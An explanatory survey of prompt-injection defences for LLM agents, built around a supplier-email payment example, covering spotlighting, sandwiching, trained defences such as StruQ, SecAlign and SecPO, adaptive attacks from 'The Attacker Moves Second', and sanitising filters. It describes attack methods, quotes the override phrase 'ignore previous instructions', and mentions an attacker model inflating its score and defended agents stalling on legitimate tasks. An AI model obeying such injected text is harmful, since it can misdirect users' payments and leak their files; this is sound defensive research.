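# In-context defences against prompt injection behind input sanitisation and context isolation

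## Prompt injection and the three places to stop it

Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes into material a language model will read, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take text as input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents, web pages or emails the task brings in. Anyone who can write part of that text can try to steer the output. The usual damage with a plain chatbot is a bad answer, but the output of an agent, a program that runs a model in a loop and lets it use tools, can send emails, edit files or move money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, still described the problem as unsolved at a trade conference in 2026.

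### Direct and indirect injection

Riley Goodside showed in September 2022 that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to ignore the task and write something else. Shortly afterwards, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness of websites that build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it. A visitor who types a fragment of command language into the name field can get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a prompt that worked the same way, but in an April 2023 update he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,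 with the model designs of the time.

Goodside typed the attack himself, which makes it a direct injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an injection "direct" when the attacker is the system's main user and "indirect" when a third party controls something the system will read. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. They already listed email as a delivery route. Agents are especially exposed because so much of their work is reading other people's text.

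### Why a model has no firm boundary

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and arranges them in one sequence. That sequence fills the context window, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The table has one entry per token, so "pay" gets the same numbers in the user's request and in a stranger's email. In the layers that follow, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, whoever wrote them. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token, including the tokens that make up a tool call.

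Chat systems put special markers around the developer's instructions, the user's turn and tool results, and training teaches the model to weigh these differently. But the markers sit in the same sequence as everything else, and how well they work depends on what the model has learned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering but not a hard boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts LLMs with databases, writing that inside an LLM there is "only ever 'next token'".

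Models still distinguish instructions from data only to a degree. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of this separation in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* None of the early 2024 models they tested achieved high separation, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the model less useful. Changing the architecture seems to work better. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of data tokens, so that "pay" in an email gets different numbers from "pay" in an instruction. They report much higher separation with no loss of performance, and more robustness on injection benchmarks. The rotation makes the boundary clearer but doesn't enforce it, because the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as the rest.

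Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that nothing can make it perfect while trusted and untrusted text share one pipeline. They start from a standard formula in statistics. Take an internal representation from the model and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The best possible guesser errs with probability

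P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sets of representations have identical distributions) to 1 (they do not overlap at all). At a TV of 0.9 the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time, and only at 1 does the error vanish. For single embeddings the overlap is obvious, since instructions and emails use the same words. For the deeper layers, where the model has context to go on, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, and that assumption carries a good deal of the argument. Designs like ASIDE are attempts to shrink the overlap. The theorem also concerns perfection only. A model that errs once in a million cases falls short of it just as one that errs every other time does.

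### A supplier's email

Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to find a supplier's bank details in the supplier's latest email and prepare a payment. The assistant can search the inbox, read messages and draft bank transfers. The email's author is an outsider, who may be the supplier, an impostor or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Because the defence cannot distinguish these cases, untrusted text means any text an outsider could have written or altered, including the supplier's honest emails.

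The outsider might include an instruction, say to forward the clerk's other invoices to an outside address before paying. Or the email might give the attacker's account number, with a line telling the assistant to use it in place of any other. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, distinguish control-flow manipulation, where injected text changes which tools the agent calls, from data-flow manipulation, where it changes the values that go into a call. (A false number with no instruction attached is ordinary invoice fraud and not prompt injection, but the money goes astray all the same.)

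In many agents, the email goes directly to the model that acts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the agents it covers have no deliberate isolation policy and that results from successive tools all enter one shared context. The results stay there, so the model processes the email again at every later decision. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on undefended agents. In tasks with a trajectory length of four, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded in 60.53% of cases, against 15.38% in the second round, 5.88% in the third and none in the fourth. Part of that drop may occur because an agent that receives an instruction late has few calls left in which to carry it out.

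A developer can intervene before that happens by sanitising the email. A filter checks it before any model uses it for the task, and removes, rewrites or blocks whatever looks like an instruction. The filter may well remove the request to forward invoices, but it will probably leave the false account number, because the clerk needs an account number from this email. Wen and colleagues note that filters also flag harmless text and benign third-party requests as malicious. A filter could wrongly pass or wrongly block a line such as "please use our new account from June", because an honest supplier or a fraudster could write it word for word.

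Further along, context isolation puts a boundary between two models. An isolated reader opens the email and returns only a restricted value, here an account number in a fixed format. The acting model, which chooses the tool calls, never receives the surrounding text, including the request to forward invoices. It does receive the account number, so if the injection leads the reader to return the attacker's account, the acting model gets a wrong answer in the correct format. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out this gap early, with the example of a hotel listing containing an injection that makes the model always pick that hotel.

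An in-context defence leaves the email in the context window and relies on the model to treat it as data. The developer might mark off the email with delimiters, repeat the clerk's request after it, add examples of injections and correct responses, or train the model to ignore instructions in such text. The model can still read the whole email, which helps when the clerk wants more from it than one number.

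With input sanitisation and context isolation in place, the email no longer enters the acting model's context window, but whatever the filter leaves of it still enters the isolated reader's. In-context defences such as marking and training can help the reader return the right number. In the acting model, they can only guard against what the returned value can carry, which is very little for an account number and a lot for a free-text summary.

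### Measuring attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Residual attack success is the ASR with a given set of defences switched on. An assistant that refuses to open any email would have an ASR of zero, so the measure means little without benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks a defended system completes when nobody is attacking it.

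Many studies take these figures from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has user tasks and injection tasks, which are attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases, 144 of them in the bank. In one bank case, which resembles the supplier's email, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

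In each case, the agent receives the user's request and starts calling tools, and one of the results contains the attack text in a place where an outsider could plausibly have written it. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another model as judge because an injection might hijack it too. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so percentages from different years may not refer to the same cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the benchmark on newer models, running 13 LLMs from six providers through the four suites.

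The scores depend on the mix of cases. In many of them, the user's task only requires reading while the attack requires writing, so a defence does well simply by withholding tools the task does not need. Doing that reduced the ASR of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. The supplier's email is similar, because both the clerk and the attacker want a payment. A low average can hide poor results on such cases. The scores can also mislead when third parties give helpful instructions. *StepGuard* (2026) pairs AgentDojo with a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which emphasises longer workflows, changing plans and outside instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that makes the model disregard every instruction in a tool result could score better on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn.

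Scores also depend on the attack used. A static attack is a text fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. AgentDojo's standard static attack tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Against undefended GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names for the model and the user, but in 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user. Since one wrong name can halve the success rate, a low rate against a single static attack is weak evidence that a defence is strong.

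An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. A mild version tries several fixed texts and keeps whichever works best on each task, which raised success in the AgentDojo experiments by another 10%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) test much stronger attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. These attackers propose a text, score the result and revise the text, using search algorithms, reinforcement learning or human testers, with a large computing budget. The researchers count a defence as robust only if all of these attacks fail, and the in-context defences they tested on their own did not meet that standard.

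### What it would mean to hold

An in-context defence could "hold" behind a filter and an isolated reader in three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

In the most modest sense, the inner defence holds if it lowers residual attack success. Suppose the outer layers alone let through 2% of AgentDojo's 629 cases, about 13 attacks, and adding delimiters and a reminder lowers that to 1%, about 6. The inner defence has then held in this sense, but the evidence is weak. The 629 cases reuse only 27 attacker goals, and a difference of seven attacks could be due to one of those goals, or to chance.

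A more demanding test is whether the reduction survives an adaptive attacker. For a fair comparison, the system with the inner defence and the system without it must each face an attack tuned to that system. An attack tuned to the outer layers and reused unchanged on the full set is a static attack on the inner defence. The inner defence might pass the modest test and fail this one if the attacker can find wording that gets past the filter and also defeats the reminder. Even a defence that only slows the attacker may have some value. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and failed tool calls can reveal the attacker.

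The last sense is a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues recall that formal security properties cover all possible attackers within stated limits, for instance on computing power. No measured ASR, even 0%, can establish that. If Pant and colleagues are right, an in-context defence cannot supply a perfect guarantee, since it works inside the shared pipeline. Their theorem does not cover designs in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead. A system can therefore offer a guarantee to which its in-context defence contributes nothing. For example, if the bank connection only accepts accounts that the clerk's firm has already verified, it will reject a new account number from the email, whatever the email led either model to write.

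## Defences inside the context window, tested alone

In-context defences work either by changing the prompt or by training the model. Most of the evidence on them comes from tests without input sanitisation or context isolation.

### Changing the prompt

Without a defence, the prompt holds the clerk's request and then the email as the inbox tool returned it. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, a family of three ways to make the email look different from the rest of the prompt. In the simplest, called delimiting, software puts a marker before and after the email, and the developer instructs the model to treat anything between the markers as data. An attacker who knows the marker can write a closing one into the email, so that the text after it appears to be outside the markers. Using a new random marker for each request prevents this trick.

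Datamarking replaces every space in the email with an unusual character, so the model receives "please^use^our^new^account^from^June". The developer explains in the instructions what the character means. Because the mark recurs throughout the text, an attacker can't end the marked section by writing a closing delimiter.

Encoding rewrites the email in a code such as Base64 or ROT13. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "account" becomes "nppbhag". Nothing in the encoded text looks like an instruction, but the model has to decode the email to use it, which exposes it to the attacker's instruction again. The model also has to decode reliably. Base64 encodes digits as well as letters, so a decoding error could change a digit in the account number.

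Sandwiching leaves the email unchanged and repeats the clerk's request after it, so that the model reads the real task last. Nasr and colleagues trace both spotlighting and sandwiching to the idea that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants. Repeating the request strengthens it but gives the model no rule for how to treat the email.

A warning is a rule that the developer adds to the context, such as a line saying that emails may contain instructions from strangers and that the model must not act on them. Early warnings were short lines forbidding a behaviour, and Nasr and colleagues recall that attackers quickly learned to override them by stating the opposite. Later warnings are longer, and some have wording tuned by an algorithm.

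The developer can also put worked examples ahead of the real email. One might show an invented message with a planted request to share files, followed by a response that uses the needed facts from the message and ignores the request. Models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so an example can demonstrate the behaviour that a warning only describes. However, the attacker's email does not have to resemble any of the examples. Nasr and colleagues did not test attacks against this method, so there is less evidence about how well it works.

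This extra text can make the model less likely to produce the call that forwards the clerk's invoices, but nothing in the prompt can stop the call once the model has produced it.

### Changing the model

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They train a model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it fits the higher ones. For example, it should follow a request in the supplier's email to put an invoice number in the payment reference, because that fits the clerk's request, but not a request to forward other suppliers' invoices. The model has to judge the fit itself, and a skilled attacker will write an instruction that seems to fit.

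StruQ, also from 2024, is stricter. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO* that it gives untrusted data its own message type. The software that assembles the prompt wraps the email in this type, and a well-written library ensures that nothing inside the email can end it. The developers then fine-tune the model on simulated injections so that it learns to follow only the trusted prompt. The software enforces where the data begins and ends, but the model relies on training to ignore instructions within it. Attackers can still include imitation markers or a fake assistant reply, which the software treats as plain text but the model may not.

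SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign train on pairs of responses. The developers take an ordinary instruction with some accompanying data, and insert an instruction from a different example at the beginning or end of the data, using a fixed template. The good response, y⁺, is what the undefended model writes when the injection is absent. The bad response, y⁻, is what it writes when it carries out the injected instruction. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then teaches the model to prefer the good one. For any response y, let

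r(y) = log [ π(y | injected input) / π₀(y | injected input) ]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the undefended model. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

where σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the undefended model acts as an anchor. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability and y⁻ loses it, both measured against the undefended model. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks got through.

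### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published their retest of 12 defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take.

Their attacks all repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the promising ones and update the method for proposing more. Four families of attack fill in these steps differently:

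- Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which token replacements would make the wanted output more probable. The researchers consider these unreliable on text and used them against one defence only.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, receives the target's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per case, training adjusts the attacking model towards whatever scored well.
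- The search attack is an evolutionary algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, because a bare record of success or failure gives the search nothing to climb. It stops after 800 queries.
- Human testers do the same by hand, and the researchers ran a public contest to recruit them.

Only four of the 12 defences are in-context defences against prompt injection: spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. RPO, an automatically optimised prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. The reinforcement-learning attack beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%.

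Four more defences are detectors that screen text for injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. The last two defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text, and the attacker passed that check while switching the model to another task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags tool calls that recur. The search attack beat it in 76% of cases on one model, and in 95% once the attacker knew the design.

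The researchers tested spotlighting (in its delimiting form) and sandwiching on 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace suites. They left out the banking suite, the closest to the supplier's email, because they considered it less realistic for current agents.

| Model | Prompting defence | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
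| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| | Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| | Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

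According to the paper's summary, the two defences let through as little as 1% of static attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. In the table, the 1% is for spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which was already trained to resist prompt injection and let through only 5% without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, spotlighting still let through 28% of static attacks. The adaptive figure holds for three of the four models, where the defences barely slowed the attacker. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either one.

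GPT-5 Mini is the exception. On this model, spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from about 60 of the 80 cases to about 38. The choice of cases would not easily explain a drop that large. But the search ran once per case, and the researchers report high variance between runs. They expect a larger search budget to break this model too.

They also saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked on the same models with and without a prompting defence. One common kind presents the attacker's task as a step that must come before the user's own. Sandwiching does little against this, since it only emphasises the task that the attacker's step supposedly serves. If the observation is right, an attacker who has found wording that beats the bare model often needs no new wording to beat the reminder. The observation is qualitative, however, and the GPT-5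 Mini result suggests that success rates can differ even where the types of attack do not.

The trained defences did no better. In the StruQ test, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of its answer, a much less serious outcome than an unauthorised bank transfer. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system-level messages. Early in training, the attacker also learned to inflate its score by repeating the phrase many times, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Against Meta SecAlign, they measured tool calls on AgentDojo, and the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases.

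Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also did not protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the classifier during training did work, within limits.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges covering ten models and five defences. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and every pairing ran both with and without a defence. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was on. They beat all 40 challenges and produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

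The share of successful submissions rose in some cases and fell in others. With spotlighting, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. With sandwiching, it rose from 5.3% to 12.0% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 14.3% to 7.8% on Grok 4. Each defence was tested in only one scenario, and entrants decided how hard to try, so these changes are not reliable evidence that either defence helped or hurt.

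On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% after 800 queries. The human result combines everyone's attempts, however, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The researchers warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. For each defence, they kept the original benchmark where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The 100% for StruQ and the 96% for Meta SecAlign therefore don't show which of the two is stronger. The researchers argue that static tests give misleading results, and they don't need a ranking to make that argument.

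### Prompting defences on newer models

Two groups retested spotlighting and sandwiching in 2026. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, used static attacks on three open models, and the results depended heavily on the model. On Gemma 4 12B, 39.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence, 34.1% with sandwiching and 43.9% with spotlighting. On Nemotron 3 Nano, sandwiching cut the success rate from 11.7% to 6.3%, while spotlighting barely changed it. On Qwen3.8 27B, spotlighting cut the rate from 5.8% to 0.9%, matching the researchers' own training method on that benchmark.

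In both this study and the October 2025 one, spotlighting helped most on the model that was hardest to attack without it. Perhaps better models follow the developer's rule about the markers more faithfully, though neither study tests this.

Sandwiching can also lower a model's performance when there is no attack. It cut Gemma's score on BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool use, from 57.0 to 33.0, and Nemotron's score on a set of office tasks from 21.3 to 12.9.

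Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, ran an adaptive retest. Their toolkit takes existing benchmarks of useful work, finds places where an outsider could have planted text, and optimises an attack for each. It separates bystanders, whose text the agent merely comes across, from participants, whose information the task needs. The supplier is a participant that may legitimately set the amount on its own bill but has no authority over the clerk's other invoices. If the supplier changes that amount, it does not count as an injection, but if an unrelated email changes the same payment, it does.

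With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model and an adaptive attacker, sandwiching cut attack success from 50.0% to 20.8% on personal-assistant tasks, from 45.9% to 24.7% on customer service, and from 44.4% to 22.2% on command-line work. Spotlighting cut it to 25.0%, 20.0% and 37.8% respectively. The prompts roughly halved attack success in most settings. Sandwiching lowered task completion by 7 to 13 percentage points, and spotlighting by 2 to 4.

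Prompting worked better in these tests than in those of Nasr and colleagues, perhaps partly because the attacker had a smaller budget. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 12 rounds of optimisation, whereas the earlier search could continue for 800 queries and typically needed 13 or 14 on the weaker models. The agents in the two studies also faced different tasks. Nobody has rerun the test with the larger budget, so the reduction may reflect a real obstacle to attackers or only a delay.

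Agents were more vulnerable to attacks that redirect an action they were going to take anyway, such as a payment, than to attacks that add a new action. An attacker could use the supplier's email for either. Other models were less vulnerable than DeepSeek, but GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each still let through more than 20% of the attacks on personal-assistant tasks.

### Training against stronger attacks

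Chen and colleagues, whose Berkeley group also worked on StruQ and Meta SecAlign, accept that adaptive attacks broke Meta SecAlign and offer two explanations. The first is that the DPO loss keeps the new model close to the undefended one even on injected inputs, where the undefended model obeys the attacker.

Their replacement, SecPO, changes one term. An ideal model would respond to an injected email as the undefended model responds to the same email without the injection. During training the developers planted the injection themselves, so they have the clean version and can compute that response. The new quantity is

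r(y) = log [ π(y | injected input) / π₀(y | clean input) ]

and the rest of the loss stays as it was. For any single example, both losses push the model in the same direction. SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the injection did most to change the undefended model's preference, and more gently on those it already handled well.

The second explanation is that Meta SecAlign was trained on weak attacks from a fixed template. SecPO's developers attack the model as it trains and train it on the strongest of 240 attempts. The same remedy had worked for image classifiers. They tested SecPO on AgentDojo with the search attack from "The Attacker Moves Second", allowing 800 attempts per case. The attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta SecAlign. One of the three trains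 its own attacking model by reinforcement learning, so the improvement extends beyond the kind of search used in training.

This is the best adaptive result so far for a defence of this type, and it shows that training can help, but the developers measured it themselves. They assume that the attacker cannot see the model's weights, and their definition of the problem excludes cases where the model should follow an instruction found in data, such as the supplier's honest request for a payment reference. Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary usefulness.

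*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also changes the training signal, by scoring individual tokens. An agent under attack often does both the real task and the injected one, such as preparing the clerk's payment and forwarding the invoices. DPO and similar methods score a response as a whole, so their training signal doesn't identify which part was wrong. In SecOPD, the model responds to an injected input, and the undefended model then scores every token of that response as if the injection were absent. Training raises the probability of tokens that serve the real task and lowers the probability of those that serve the injection.

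The group measured attack success with PISmith, a method that trains a separate attack model for each target. The test cases came from Zverev and colleagues' benchmark of how well models separate instructions from data. PISmith succeeded in 9.0% of cases against SecOPD, 94.0% against Meta SecAlign and 97.9% against the undefended model. Earlier attacks on Meta SecAlign had succeeded far less often, at 28.9% for static attacks and 5.5% for a basic adaptive one, so an adaptive attack is evidently not always a serious test.

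RAISED starts from a different complaint, that trained defences make agents less useful. In one example from Dhouib and colleagues, an agent changing a password needs a verification code, which its tools can retrieve. The undefended model fetches the code and finishes the task, but a defended model stops to ask the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the whole task alone. The researchers suggest that defensive training constantly penalises acting on directions in tool results and seldom rewards it, so the model learns to avoid following them altogether.

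To counter this, a frozen copy of the model generates small tool-use tasks, many of which can only be completed by following legitimate guidance in a tool's output. It solves the tasks, then writes injections for them. A second copy is trained on clean and injected versions of each task. For both versions, the training target is the frozen copy's token probabilities on the clean one.

On Gemma, RAISED cut static attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell by one point. SecAlign++, the Meta SecAlign recipe applied to the same model, reached 1.1% but lost seven points of utility. It lost sixteen points of utility on AgentDyn, where agents must follow some outside instructions. Training SecAlign++ for longer on Nemotron cut attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a Python coding test fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

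Dhouib and colleagues limit their security claims to static attacks. They tried PISmith, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They point out that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness, and they left those runs out of their results. How RAISED would perform against the attacks that broke Meta SecAlign is therefore unknown.

A defence can also mark untrusted content in the model's internal representation instead of in the text. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) keeps the model frozen and adds small trained networks at every layer but the first. The software that assembles the prompt tracks which tokens came from the email, and at those positions the networks adjust the internal representation to signal "do not execute". No text in the email can create or remove this mark, whereas an attacker can at least imitate a delimiter.

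Static attacks mostly failed against the defence. On Qwen3.5 9B, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero on AgentDojo, and from 35.3% to 6.4% on hijacking attempts collected from players of an online injection game. On the same game data, sandwiching reduced it only to 25.8% and spotlighting to 34.5%. The model could still quote marked text exactly in all 500 test passages, which is useful when the text contains an account number. A simpler edit at the same positions did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from applying the edit to the untrusted text, and less from the network that computes it.

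The mark is secure, but an attacker can still interfere with the model's reaction to it. Penman acknowledges that the model computes this reaction from internal states that the attacker's text also influences. When an attacking model rewrote the injections, 10.8% succeeded with the overlay and 97% without it. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, which fell to 14% after a short round of adversarial training that changed only the overlay.

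## Sanitising untrusted text before the model reads it

The value of an in-context defence behind a filter depends on which injections the filter misses. If the filter removes the supplier's request to forward invoices, the defence isn't needed against that request. Otherwise, the model receives the same email as it would without the filter.

### Four ways to filter

| Mechanism | Input | Operation | Output |
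|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Untrusted text | Ordinary code searches for listed characters or phrases | The text with the matches removed or encoded |
| Blocking classifier | Untrusted text | A trained model judges whether the text contains an injection | The whole text, or nothing |
| Deletion | Untrusted text, sometimes with the user's task | A model picks out suspected instructions | The original text without them |
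| Rewriting | Untrusted text and the user's task | A model writes a new version | The new version |

Pattern rules come from web security, where code removes or encodes dangerous characters. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a filter for a language model has to judge meaning instead. A rule against "ignore previous instructions" will not catch a polite request for the clerk's invoices.

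Classifiers learn to detect injections from examples of clean and injected text. Meta's PromptGuard, for instance, is a small language model, DeBERTa, with extra training for this task. PIGuard is similar but adjusted to flag harmless text less often. A blocking classifier accepts or rejects the text as a whole, so a single suspicious line can block an entire email.

A filter can delete injected instructions from an email and keep the rest. DataFilter, released in October 2025, does this with a model trained to return its input without them. A rewriting filter can also leave out anything the task does not need, suspicious or not.

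### Deleting suspected instructions

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, use an ordinary LLM with no special training as a guard. They prompt it to say whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to quote the injected part. Code then finds the quoted words in the original and deletes them. Models often change spaces and punctuation when they quote, so the search allows other characters between the words. The search can still fail if the guard misquotes a word.

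PromptArmor tests its defence on AgentDojo's 629 cases with four static attacks, counting an attack as successful in a case if any of the four worked. Attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence and in none with GPT-4.1 as the guard. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones.

Weaker guards did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% of contaminated results and flagged 11.2% of clean ones, even with a definition of prompt injection in its prompt. Without the definition, it missed 60%. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest open model tested, flagged 63% of clean results. When it could reason before answering, it missed 76% of the injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

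For an adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, a tool that mutates attack templates and keeps the ones that work. The five best templates against PromptArmor succeeded in 0.34% of cases. Adapting to the guard also seems to have made the templates weaker in general. Against undefended agents, they succeeded in 37.0% of cases, compared with 70.5% for templates tuned to such agents. But the attacker was looking for templates to reuse across many cases, which is harder than tailoring an attack to each case, and later tests of PromptArmor produced very different results.

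### Making the filter obey on purpose

Detection gets harder as documents get longer, because the injection becomes a smaller part of the text. Geng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. PromptGuard missed 50% to 99% of the contaminated documents. Their own implementation of PromptArmor, with GPT-4o as the guard, missed 24% to 75% of attacks that combined several well-known tricks.

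Their alternative, PISanitizer, does not ask a model to recognise an injection. It gets a model to obey the injection and looks at which words had that effect:

1. Software gives the document to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt telling it to do whatever the document tells it to do.
2. The model produces a single token. The filter ignores the token itself and records how much attention the model paid to each token of the document while producing it.
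3. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which assign their weights separately. For document token k, the filter averages the weights a over the H heads in each layer and takes the highest layer average as the token's score: sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ aₖˡʰ. Taking the maximum keeps uninformative layers from diluting the signal.
4. An injection is usually a run of neighbouring words, so the filter smooths the scores along the document, finds the peaks and joins those that lie close together. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold.
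5. The process repeats until there is nothing left to delete, up to five times.

The prompt in the first step is unrelated to the user's task. When the researchers used the user's question instead, the model also attended to the passages that answered it, and the filter deleted them. On a question-answering test with no attack, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.42, whereas it stayed at 0.59 with the unrelated prompt.

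Across the six tasks, no static attack succeeded in more than 4% of cases, and the filter removed an average of less than one token per clean document.

Geng and colleagues argue that making an injection evade the filter also makes it less effective. A model has to pay attention to an instruction to follow it, and the filter deletes whatever gets that attention, so more compelling injections are easier to find.

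However, this argument depends on the same text having a similar effect in two settings. The filter's model is told to obey the document, while the acting model is given the clerk's request, and the two may be different models. An attacker needs text that the acting model follows but that receives little attention in the filter. The argument is a reason to expect such text to be rare, but it doesn't rule it out.

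The researchers looked for such text in six ways. They repeated the injection, made it conditional on the prompt, padded it to break up the peaks, and ran automated searches for wording that would attract little attention. These attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time with the filter and 35% to 82% without it. One search aimed for both influence and low attention, and the researchers found that these goals conflicted, which supports their argument. But both searches used gradient methods, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on text, and the researchers did not use a language model as an attacker.

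In the static results, the plainest attack, which states the instruction with no added pressure, had the highest success rates, at 4% on two of the tasks. Such attacks may be a way round the filter, but the evidence is slight because 4% is only four of the 100 documents in each task. Geng and colleagues accept that these "weak" attacks could be a limitation and suggest combining PISanitizer with a trained model such as Meta SecAlign, though they did not test the combination.

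### Rewriting what the tools return

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) puts two LLM filters, called firewalls, between an agent and its tools. The tool-output firewall receives the user's task and the tool's result, and writes a cleaned version of the result for the agent. The tool-input firewall removes information that the task doesn't require from the agent's tool calls. It doesn't change what the agent reads, but it could remove the clerk's other invoices from an email that an attacker has tricked the agent into sending.

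The firewalls were tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a static attack. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks completed while an injection is present.

| Firewall | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
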